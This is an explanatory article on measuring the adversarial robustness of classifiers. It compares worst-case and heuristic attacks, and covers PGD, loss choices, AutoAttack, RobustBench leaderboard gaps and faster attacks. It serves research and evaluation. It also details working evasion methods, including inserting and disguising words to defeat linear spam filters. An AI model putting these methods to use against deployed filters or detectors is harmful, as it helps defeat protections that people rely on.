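# Worst-case and quasi-worst-case attacks in measuring the adversarial robustness of classifiers

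## What is measured, and how the two attackers differ

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Developers usually grade a classifier by its accuracy, the share of a test set (inputs kept out of training) that it labels correctly. Accuracy on unaltered inputs can be a poor guide to how well the classifier labels inputs that someone has tampered with. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes give wrong labels by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer could notice. An altered input that the classifier labels wrongly is called an adversarial example.

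A classifier's adversarial robustness is the share of inputs it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. A tester has to measure this share by attacking the classifier, so the result depends on the attacker as well as on the classifier. A *worst-case* attacker knows everything about the classifier and finds an alteration that causes an error whenever one exists. A *quasi-worst-case* attacker works under the same limit but can miss some of these alterations because its search, its knowledge, or both are incomplete. Worst-case attacks usually take too much computation to run, so most published figures come from quasi-worst-case attackers and can be higher than the figures a worst-case attacker would have produced.

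### What the attacker may change

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask every tester to write down a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted alterations. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

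The permitted alterations of an input $x$ make up its perturbation set, $S(x)$. Most studies of images use everything within some distance ε of the original:

$$S(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, so an ℓ2 ball limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. The ℓ0 distance counts the changed coordinates, regardless of how much each one changes. A value of ε means little unless the distance is also given. For example, with 100 coordinates, changing each by 0.1 is a step of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 1.0 in ℓ2.

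ε is kept small on the assumption that the correct label then stays the same throughout the perturbation set. If the set is large enough to include changes that turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that correctly answers 8 is counted as wrong. In some fields, closeness is the wrong limit. A malware author can rewrite a program as much as they like provided it still does its damage, so the natural perturbation set for malware is every program with the same behaviour.

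Here, an attack succeeds if it makes the classifier give any wrong label. Some studies consider *targeted* attacks, which are harder because they must produce one particular wrong label.

### Why an attack's figure can only be too high

Take $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a classifier $f$. Let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. True robust accuracy is

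$$R_{\text{true}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

The minimum equals 1 only if the classifier is right at every point of the perturbation set. One bad point anywhere drags it to 0. An attack $A$, by contrast, submits one point $A(x_i)$ from the set, and measured robust accuracy is the share of inputs that survive it:

$$R_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i))=y_i]$$

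The smallest value over a set cannot exceed the value at any one member of it. Each term of the first sum is therefore no larger than the matching term of the second, and

$$R_{\text{true}}\le R_A\quad\text{for every attack } A$$

$R_A$ overestimates $R_{\text{true}}$ by the share of inputs that have an adversarial example that $A$ missed. This holds for any classifier and any attack that stays inside the perturbation set.

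An adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust at that input. If an attack fails to find one, even after many hours, one may still exist. Ruling that out requires a certificate, a proof that the perturbation set contains no adversarial example.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write the same relation in terms of loss, a numerical penalty for wrong answers. Their true adversarial risk averages the highest loss in each perturbation set, and their surrogate risk averages the loss at the points that a particular attack picks. They call the gap between the two the model's *obscurity* to that attack. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, obscurity equals the amount by which the attack overestimates robust accuracy. They contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average loss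 on a sample is an unbiased estimate. An attack can only underestimate adversarial risk, and adding more test inputs does not reduce that error.

*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a software library of attacks, gives an example of how far measured robust accuracy can exceed the true value. The test set has two inputs, and there are two attacks, one of which fools the classifier only on input 1 and the other only on input 2. Either attack alone gives a measured robust accuracy of 50%. Using whichever attack works best *on each input* gives 0%, the true value. Running both attacks separately and reporting the lower average accuracy would still be off by 50 percentage points.

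### Knowledge and search

An attacker can miss an adversarial example because it has too little information about the classifier or, separately, because it doesn't search thoroughly enough.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) lists five kinds of knowledge an attacker might have: the training data, the way raw objects become numerical features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters, and feedback from the running system. The list should also include the details of any defence and the outcome of any random draws the classifier makes. In a study of spam filters, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) points out that an attacker who has the features, the decision rule and its weights gains nothing from also having the training data or feedback. An attacker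 with the parameters and gradients (the rates at which the loss changes as each input value changes) is usually called *white-box*, and an attacker with only the outputs, or with no access at all, is called *black-box*.

If a defence adds fresh noise each time it classifies something, Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep that noise secret even from a fully informed attacker, provided the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. "Full knowledge" thus means everything except the random draws that the classifier has yet to make. Any secret, in their view, should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. Fresh noise meets this standard, but a single fixed vector added to every output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

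An attacker also has to search the permitted changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines the worst-case perturbation as a permitted change $\delta$ that makes the loss on $x+\delta$ as high as possible. Finding it is a maximisation problem that is usually hard to solve for a neural network. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the attacker can move each value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each value has up to 17 settings. The perturbation set of one image then has up to $17^{3072}$ members, roughly $10^{3780}$, which is too many to check one by one. The attacker must either exploit the classifier's structure to cover the whole set or use a heuristic that searches only promising parts of it and may miss the worst case.

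| | Complete search | Incomplete search |
|---|---|---|
| **Full knowledge** | Worst-case attack; measured and true robust accuracy coincide | Quasi-worst-case, e.g. following the classifier's gradients for a fixed number of steps |
| **Incomplete knowledge** | Quasi-worst-case, e.g. an exact solution for a surrogate model that stands in for the hidden classifier | Quasi-worst-case, e.g. a limited number of queries to a classifier with hidden parameters |

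*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box attacks as the ends of one spectrum, ordered by the number of queries the attacker may make. In the limit of infinitely many queries, which no real attacker comes close to, the attacker knows the classifier's function exactly, so not knowing its parameters no longer matters.

"Quasi-worst-case" is a working label for three of the four cells. It has no settled definition, and searches of the web and research archives found no paper that uses the exact phrase. Some papers use similar terms. Uesato and colleagues describe searching for "approximately worst-case examples". *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses "fast worst case attacks" for attacks that do the best they can within limited complexity. It limits complexity to save computation, since running a set of 11 attacks means attacking every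 test image 11 times. Both phrases concern only the search, so they don't cover an attacker who searches well but on the wrong model.

### Other things that "worst case" means

Readers of this literature will meet the term in several other senses, and one of them points in the opposite direction.

In the older security literature, "worst-case" mostly describes the attacker's knowledge. Biggio and colleagues call an attacker with perfect knowledge the worst-case setting and say it gives a lower bound on performance under attack. This bound holds if the attacker also searches completely. But their own attack on support vector machines (a family of classifiers that predates today's deep networks) uses gradient descent, which can stop at a point that is only locally the best, so it belongs in the top right cell of the table above. Some current papers use the term just as loosely. *Towards Million-Scale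 Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) describes white-box gradient attacks as evaluating worst-case performance, then notes that a standard one struggles when a defence obscures the gradients. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more carefully, calling a white-box result an empirical upper bound on the true worst case.

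Carlini and Wagner use "worst case" in yet another sense. Their attacks are targeted, so for each image they must choose a wrong label to aim at. They report an average case (a wrong label picked at random), a best case (the wrong label that was easiest to reach) and a worst case (the one that was hardest), so "worst" means worst for the attacker. Their best-case column is the relevant one for judging how fragile the classifier is, because an attacker who accepts any wrong label would take the easiest.

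### Why test against the worst case at all?

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for measuring adversarial robustness. The obvious one is security, because people with something to gain will attack a spam filter, a malware detector or an ad-blocker, and the defender wants to know how it will perform under attack.

Another reason to test against an adversary is to find rare failures that could happen by chance. Real environments contain randomness that nobody can fully predict, and random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing even one failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure can tell them apart, and if a strong adversary finds nothing, that is good evidence that the system won't fail by chance.

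This argument is much stronger when a classifier passes a worst-case test than when it fails one. Passing rules out errors from any random noise within the same limit, but a failure may occur at a point so unusual that noise would practically never land on it. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) addresses this problem by relating adversarial examples to random perturbations of the same size. The argument also depends heavily on a strong adversary. If a quasi-worst-case attacker finds no adversarial example, the result is only as reliable as the attacker's search.

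Their remaining reason is scientific. On some tasks classifiers match or beat people on ordinary inputs, yet small perturbations can reduce them to random guessing, far below any human. The size of that gap between classifiers and people measures progress in a way that accuracy does not. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* gives the related reason that true worst-case robustness is a property of the network, independent of the strengths and weaknesses of any particular attack.

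A persistent objection is that real attackers are weaker than this. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect knowledge is "potentially too pessimistic", and think it more realistic that an attacker knows the learning algorithm, sends queries, and perhaps trains a surrogate on the answers. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021), which proposes a protective layer for existing classifiers, goes further and calls full transparency to the attacker "the least realistic setting". Its claims for the layer depend heavily on which attacker is assumed. The paper reports that the layer raises robust accuracy on every dataset and classifier tested, but for attackers who know about the layer, it argues only that robust accuracy will not fall below that of the classifier without it.

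Carlini and colleagues justify assuming a white-box attacker with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that says designers should assume the enemy knows the system and rely only on secrets they can replace. They add that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. Carlini and Wagner say that complete access is a realistic assumption as well as a conservative one, since an attacker can train a substitute for a hidden model and use the substitute's adversarial examples against the original.

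The complaint is partly valid for some deployments. A spam filter facing impatient spammers will probably do better than its worst-case figure, and an operator deciding whether to switch it on may reasonably care about that. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test's design should depend on its purpose, and they doubt that many people have a financial motive to fool self-driving cars. But a figure that depends on the attacker's ignorance is no longer valid once the attacker learns more. The complaint also doesn't affect the other two reasons, which apply even if there is no attacker.

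### Both attackers stay inside the same set

Neither attacker's result covers alterations outside the perturbation set. Even if a perfect attack finds no adversarial example in an ℓ∞ ball, the classifier may still fail on rotated images or on images with a sticker covering a tenth of their area. Carlini and colleagues therefore judge a defence's claim only against the perturbations it covers. If a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, an adversarial example whose ℓ∞ change is small but whose ℓ2 change exceeds 1.5 is worth publishing, but it does not break the claim. They accept that distance balls match real threats poorly, but defend their use by arguing that a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under looser conditions too.

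Robustness often does not carry over from one set to another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that a model robust to changes spread across the whole input (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) may be substantially weaker against changes concentrated in a few places (ℓ0 and ℓ1, the latter being the sum of the absolute changes). In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) used a weak one-step attack but slightly transformed the perturbation before adding it to the image. This defeated models that had withstood AutoAttack, a much stronger standard test. They conclude that defences may generalise poorly beyond their assumed threat models. The interpretation of such a result depends on the size of the transformed perturbation. If it exceeds ε, the adversarial example is outside the original set and doesn't affect the earlier score, but otherwise the example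 was inside the set and the earlier score was an overestimate.

### A classifier simple enough to solve exactly

For a linear classifier the worst-case attack takes one line of algebra. Let the classifier compute a score from 100 inputs,

$$g(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_{100}x_{100}+b$$

and answer "A" if the score is above zero and "B" otherwise. Every weight $w_i$ is either +0.1 or −0.1. Some input whose correct label is A has a score of 0.49; this is its margin. The attacker may change each of the 100 inputs by at most ε = 0.1, which is an ℓ∞ ball.

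Changing the inputs by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_{100}$ shifts the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term involves one input and no other, so the attacker can minimise them separately: lower the input where the weight is positive, raise it where the weight is negative, and go to the limit every time. That is $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and the total shift is

$$-\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{100}|w_i|=-\varepsilon\|w\|_1=-0.1\times 10=-1.0$$

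The score drops from 0.49 to −0.51 and the label flips. No permitted change can lower the score further, so this is a worst-case attack in the full sense. Setting $\varepsilon\|w\|_1=0.49$ gives 0.049 as the smallest ε that flips the label. For any smaller ε, the same algebra certifies that no permitted change can flip it. Each input contributes at most 0.01 to the drop, about a fiftieth of the original margin, but a hundred of these contributions add up in the same direction.

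The result also depends on the choice of distance. Under an ℓ2 limit, the largest possible shift in the score is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and $\|w\|_2$ is 1.0 for these weights. With the same ε = 0.1, the score falls only to 0.39 and the label does not change.

A weaker ℓ∞ attacker might know all the weights but run out of time after changing 48 inputs. The shift is then 0.48, the score stops at 0.01, and the tester wrongly records the input as robust. Another attacker might change all 100 inputs but have the sign of 26 weights wrong. Then 74 changes help and 26 hurt, so the net shift is again 0.48 and the tester makes the same mistake. With one more input changed, or one fewer sign wrong, either attacker would have flipped the label and matched the worst-case verdict. An attacker with a quarter of the signs wrong still succeeds on this input because the worst-case shift is about twice the shift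 needed, but it would fail on an input with a margin of 0.95.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli ran an attack of this kind on real email. Their filters were linear, with one feature for the presence or absence of each word, and the attacker could insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words per message. The attacker can find the best changes exactly by going through the words in order of the size of their weights, largest first, and inserting or disguising each one where that lowers the spam score, until the limit is reached. They trained eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, the two types of linear filter they compared performed very similarly. Under attack, every filter's detection score fell to zero once the limit reached between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter.

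That method works because a word's weight stays the same whatever the rest of the message contains. In a neural network, changing one input alters how much the others affect the output, so an attacker can't treat the inputs one at a time.

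## Full knowledge with heuristic search: gradient attacks and attack ensembles

Most published robustness figures for neural networks come from attacks in which the attacker has the complete model and follows its gradients to increase the loss. Such an attack can miss the worst case only because its search is imperfect.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to test image classifiers and also to train them, by feeding each network the altered images that PGD had just produced against it. "Descent" is a slightly odd name, since the attacker wants the loss to go up. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each step is

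$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\right)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{S(x)}$ moves a point to the nearest member of the perturbation set. In full, the procedure is:

1. Pick a starting point, either the original image or a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Run the image forward through the network to get the loss, then run the calculation backward to get the gradient, which has one number per pixel value.
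3. Keep only the sign of each number and move every pixel value by α in that direction. Each value has its own allowance in an ℓ∞ ball, so a value with a small gradient may as well move as far as the rest. (Under an ℓ2 limit the attacker steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.)
4. Project. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and any value outside the valid pixel range goes back into it.
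5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the label still holds, the attacker can restart from another random point. The image counts as broken if any run produces a wrong label.

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A pixel value of 120 can then range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient stays positive, five steps take it to 127 and a sixth to 129, and projection then returns it to 128.

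### Why one step is enough for a linear classifier and not for a deep one

The linear classifier of the previous section had 100 inputs, a score of 0.49 and ε = 0.1. Let the loss be minus the score. Its gradient is then $-w$ at every point, so one signed step of size ε changes each input by $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. This is the worst-case change derived in that section, and it lowers the score to −0.51. The one-step attack, called the fast gradient sign method, is therefore a complete search for any linear classifier under an ℓ∞ limit. Extra steps and restarts would not improve it, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

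In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, and a small example is enough to show the damage. Suppose a classifier has one input, which the attacker may shift by any δ between −0.1 and 0.1, and its label is right as long as this score is positive:

$$s(\delta)=0.3-2\delta-10\max(0,\,-0.025-\delta)$$

The last term is a rectified linear unit, the most common building block of neural networks. At the original input the score falls as δ increases, so a gradient attacker increases δ up to the limit of 0.1. The score there is 0.1 and the label is still correct, so the tester records the input as robust. But at δ = −0.1 the score is −0.25 and the label is wrong. An attacker that takes small steps to increase the loss never gets there from the original input, because it would first have to cross a hump at δ = −0.025, where the score rises to 0.35.

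Random starts help here because any start to the left of the hump, a region covering 37.5% of the interval, leads to the adversarial example. The probability that five independent starts all miss it is $0.625^5$, or about 10%. On a real image with thousands of pixel values, nobody knows how much of the perturbation set leads to an adversarial example, so a tester can't calculate a confidence level from the number of restarts.

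Mądry and colleagues tested how bad this problem is in practice. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five CIFAR-10 images and five MNIST images (handwritten digits). The end points lay about as far apart as random points would, yet their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist, but thought gradient methods would struggle to find them.

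That is decent evidence that PGD's answer doesn't depend much on luck, but it concerns the loss. Robust accuracy depends on the label, and two peaks with nearly the same loss can fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. On their own MNIST network, with ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, more searching kept lowering the figure:

| Attack | Starts | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
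| One signed step | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 56.1% after one signed gradient step to 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. All of these attackers have full knowledge and the same perturbation set, so the label "white-box" alone is a poor guide to how strong a test was.

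### Loss, step size and restarts

The tester has to choose what the attacker maximises. The obvious choice is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Write $z_i$ for the network's raw score for class $i$ (its *logit*) and $p_i$ for the probability that the network derives from the logits. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

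If the network is very confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other $p_i$ is almost 0, so every term nearly vanishes. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 200 higher. The multipliers are then around $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Dividing both logits by 100 cuts the difference to 2 and raises the multipliers to about 0.12. This restores the gradient without changing the label the classifier gives any input.

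Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate until they rescaled the logits. A PGD variant using cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, which would make it look very robust. The same variant with a different loss reduced it to 41.16%.

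One alternative is the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, $\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$, which is positive exactly when the label is wrong. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle defeat it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference of logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits, and DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change the DLR loss. In their comparison, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on some classifiers and never more than 5 points better.

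*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* proposes a more recent loss, *probability margin*, which is the highest wrong-class probability minus the right-class probability. On 29 leading classifiers, with the same PGD steps, it gave robust accuracies 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points lower than the best of cross-entropy, margin and DLR. The gain was largest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

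A fixed step size can also weaken a gradient attack. If the step is large, the attack keeps overshooting the maximum loss, and if it is tiny, the attack may run out of iterations before getting there. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running 1,000 steps is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, only needs to be given the total number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set points, the first of them 22% of the way through. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size hasn't changed. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Each step also includes part of the previous one, which smooths the path.

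In a rough comparison based on Croce and Hein's averages over 43 classifiers, the loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy and the best of their fixed steps, average robust accuracy was 54.84%. Switching to the margin loss or to DLR lowered it to about 50.4%, and adding the automatic step lowered it further, to 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On 11 of the 43 classifiers, the best fixed-step attack still matched or beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD lost mainly on classifiers that mask their gradients, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

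Adding restarts to an existing search cannot weaken the attack, but if the total number of steps is fixed, more restarts mean fewer steps per run. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* split 100 steps into one, two or five runs on six classifiers. The single run gave the lowest robust accuracy on all six, 0.23 to 0.46 percentage points below that of five runs.

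### Counting image by image

If no single loss or step rule is best everywhere, the tester can run several attacks, but has to combine their results image by image, as the two-input CleverHans example showed. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B breaks images 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but only images 7 to 10 survive both, so the correct figure is 40%.

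In general, the combined figure satisfies

$$R_A+R_B-1\;\le\;R_{A\text{ and }B}\;\le\;\min(R_A,R_B)$$

(or zero if the left side is negative). If two attacks each leave 60% robust accuracy, the tester therefore knows only that their combined robust accuracy is between 20%, if they break entirely different images, and 60%, if they break the same ones.

In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 33.61% of images under Auto-PGD with DLR and 31.19% under FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Its accuracy fell to 29.35% when an image counted as correct only if it withstood both of these attacks and two much weaker ones. For most of the 46 classifiers in their main results, combining the attacks made far less difference. The combined accuracy was often only a few hundredths of a percentage point below accuracy under the best single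 attack, and never more than 2.17 points below.

So the attacks usually overlap heavily, and the stronger argument for running several is that a single attack can fail badly on some classifiers. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD came within a couple of points of the best attack on many classifiers but fell 89 points short on one. FAB's largest shortfall was 59 points, and a tester who ran only one of these two attacks would have had no warning of such a failure.

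### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein packaged four attacks into a fixed test, AutoAttack, with no settings for the user to adjust:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, which spends 100 steps on each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, again with nine target labels and 100 steps for each. It looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change is within ε.
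- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so it can still work when the others have nothing to follow.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. To save time, the usual procedure runs them in order, each on only the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

AutoAttack became a standard largely because it showed how unreliable the published figures were. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported on all but one. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for 8. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack gave 52.84% against a published 52.81%, which came from a thorough evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Many of the other papers had used PGD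 with settings that did not work on their own defence, and nobody else had an easy way to check.

A test with no settings also removes a conflict of interest. The people who build a new defence usually choose the step size for the attack on it, and a poor choice makes their result look better. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should face, and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

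### How far other attacks get below AutoAttack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), its most commonly reported task is classifying CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Each entry lists the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and a "best known" accuracy, which is the lowest achieved by AutoAttack or any other attack reported to the site. AutoAttack overestimates the classifier's robust accuracy by at least the difference between the two.

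In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 99 entries. The two figures were identical for 83 of them and differed by at most 0.37 points for another 12. The remaining four were much further apart:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack behind the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with a stand-in gradient for the added component |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | The same |
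| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus adversarial examples made on the network it was built from |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts, plus Auto-PGD |

These gaps are large enough to change the ranking. AutoAttack alone would rank the larger MeanSparse network first and the neural ODE fifth, while the best known figures rank them second and sixteenth. On the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best known figure is lower than AutoAttack's for four of 38 entries, by 0.01 to 2.53 points. The entry with the largest gap is again a MeanSparse network that AutoAttack would have ranked first. Errors of 2 or 3 points are small compared with the 30-point errors in the older literature, but they tend to affect the top entries, which get the most attention, because a defence that happens to make the standard attacks less effective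 moves up the ranking.

The close match on the other entries needs some qualification. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) explain in *RobustBench* that the site excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that make random choices, or that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify something, because no standard attack works reliably on them. That is a sensible policy for a leaderboard, but it means that AutoAttack earned its good record on classifiers selected for being easy to attack with gradients.

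The best known column also depends on which attacks people have run and reported. When it matches the AutoAttack column, strong attacks may have failed to improve on AutoAttack, nobody may have run one, or nobody may have reported the result to the site. The top entry shows 73.71% in both columns, although a 2025 attack had already lowered the figure to 73.59%.

AutoAttack gives a partial warning of unreliable results. It raises a flag if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, because a search without gradients shouldn't find much that a fully informed one missed. Croce and colleagues added the flag after testing the k-Winners-Take-All network, where Square Attack had lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 further points.

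For a few classifiers, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy limits how much an attack can overestimate it. One CIFAR-10 entry has a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack figure of 32.64%, so AutoAttack overestimates its robust accuracy by at most 0.40 percentage points. However, that network was trained to be easy to certify, and it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

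### Cheaper attacks

AutoAttack is slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports evaluation times of 114.6 and 177.0 hours for the top two CIFAR-10 classifiers on a single Tesla V100 graphics processor. Researchers began looking for faster attacks soon after AutoAttack appeared, with RoBIC's "fast worst case attacks" (2021) among the early attempts. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) kept AutoAttack's component attacks but used a program to choose how to combine them, aiming for a high success rate in few steps.

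The simplest way to reduce PGD's computation is to stop once further steps cannot change the result. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that with a fixed step size, each point depends only on the one before it. If the search returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever, so the tester can stop there and get exactly the same result as the full run. Doldo and colleagues also stop the search as soon as the label changes. When PGD did change an image's label, it typically needed only two or three steps, so nearly all the computation in a long run goes to images whose labels never change.

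Pan and colleagues change the search itself. Their constraint relaxation attack lets the image move beyond ε for the first third of every 30-step cycle, then brings it back. This is meant to help the search get around obstacles like the hump in the one-input example. The attack clips each candidate to the original limit before testing whether the label has changed, so any adversarial example it reports is within ε. It targets several likely wrong labels in turn, and on later restarts it retries only the images that came close to being misclassified.

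*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* builds a single attack around its probability margin loss. The attack first either raises the highest wrong-class probability or lowers the right-class probability, then switches to optimizing the difference between the two. The paper also tests following this attack with targeted Auto-PGD.

| Attack | Classifiers | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's | Cost |
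|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with early stopping | 12 | 1.5 to 9.2 points higher, on the 11 with a comparable figure | 2% to 96% fewer steps than PGD with a 1,000-step limit |
| Constraint relaxation | 105 | Lower on 95, typically by about 0.1 points | 1/38 of AutoAttack's forward passes, 1/16 of its backward passes |
| Probability margin attack | 29 | From 0.03 points lower to 0.37 higher | About 3% of AutoAttack's running time |
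| Probability margin attack plus targeted Auto-PGD | 29 | 0.02 to 0.15 points lower | About 25% of AutoAttack's running time |

Early stopping compares less favorably with AutoAttack than its own paper suggests. Doldo and colleagues report all but one of their ImageNet results as within 1 point of RobustBench's, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable because RobustBench uses 5,000 validation images and their step counts imply that they used all 50,000. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* gives AutoAttack results for four of their five ImageNet classifiers, with matching accuracy on unaltered images, and these results are 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 9.2 points lower than theirs. The gaps are due to the cross-entropy loss rather than early stopping. On the classifier with the 9.2-point gap, PGD with cross-entropy leaves 67.55% accuracy, while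 PGD with the probability margin loss leaves 59.20%, close to AutoAttack's 58.31%.

Doldo and colleagues also argue that fixed-step PGD often beats Auto-PGD, but their numbers make this hard to accept. For one well-known CIFAR-10 network, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with 500 steps over five starts, where Croce and Hein got 61.74% with 100 steps and a single start. A larger search with the same method shouldn't do nearly 8 points worse, so something probably went wrong in the setup. The early-stopping trick is still sound, and it takes almost no effort to add.

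The other attacks in the table can replace AutoAttack with a fraction of the computation, at least on the kind of classifier that RobustBench admits. The constraint-relaxation attack owes only part of its success to the relaxation. When Pan and colleagues turned the relaxation off for six leading classifiers, robust accuracy rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 points, which for the top CIFAR-10 entry exactly matched AutoAttack's figure. The rest of the method, a margin loss with several targets, was already about as strong as AutoAttack.

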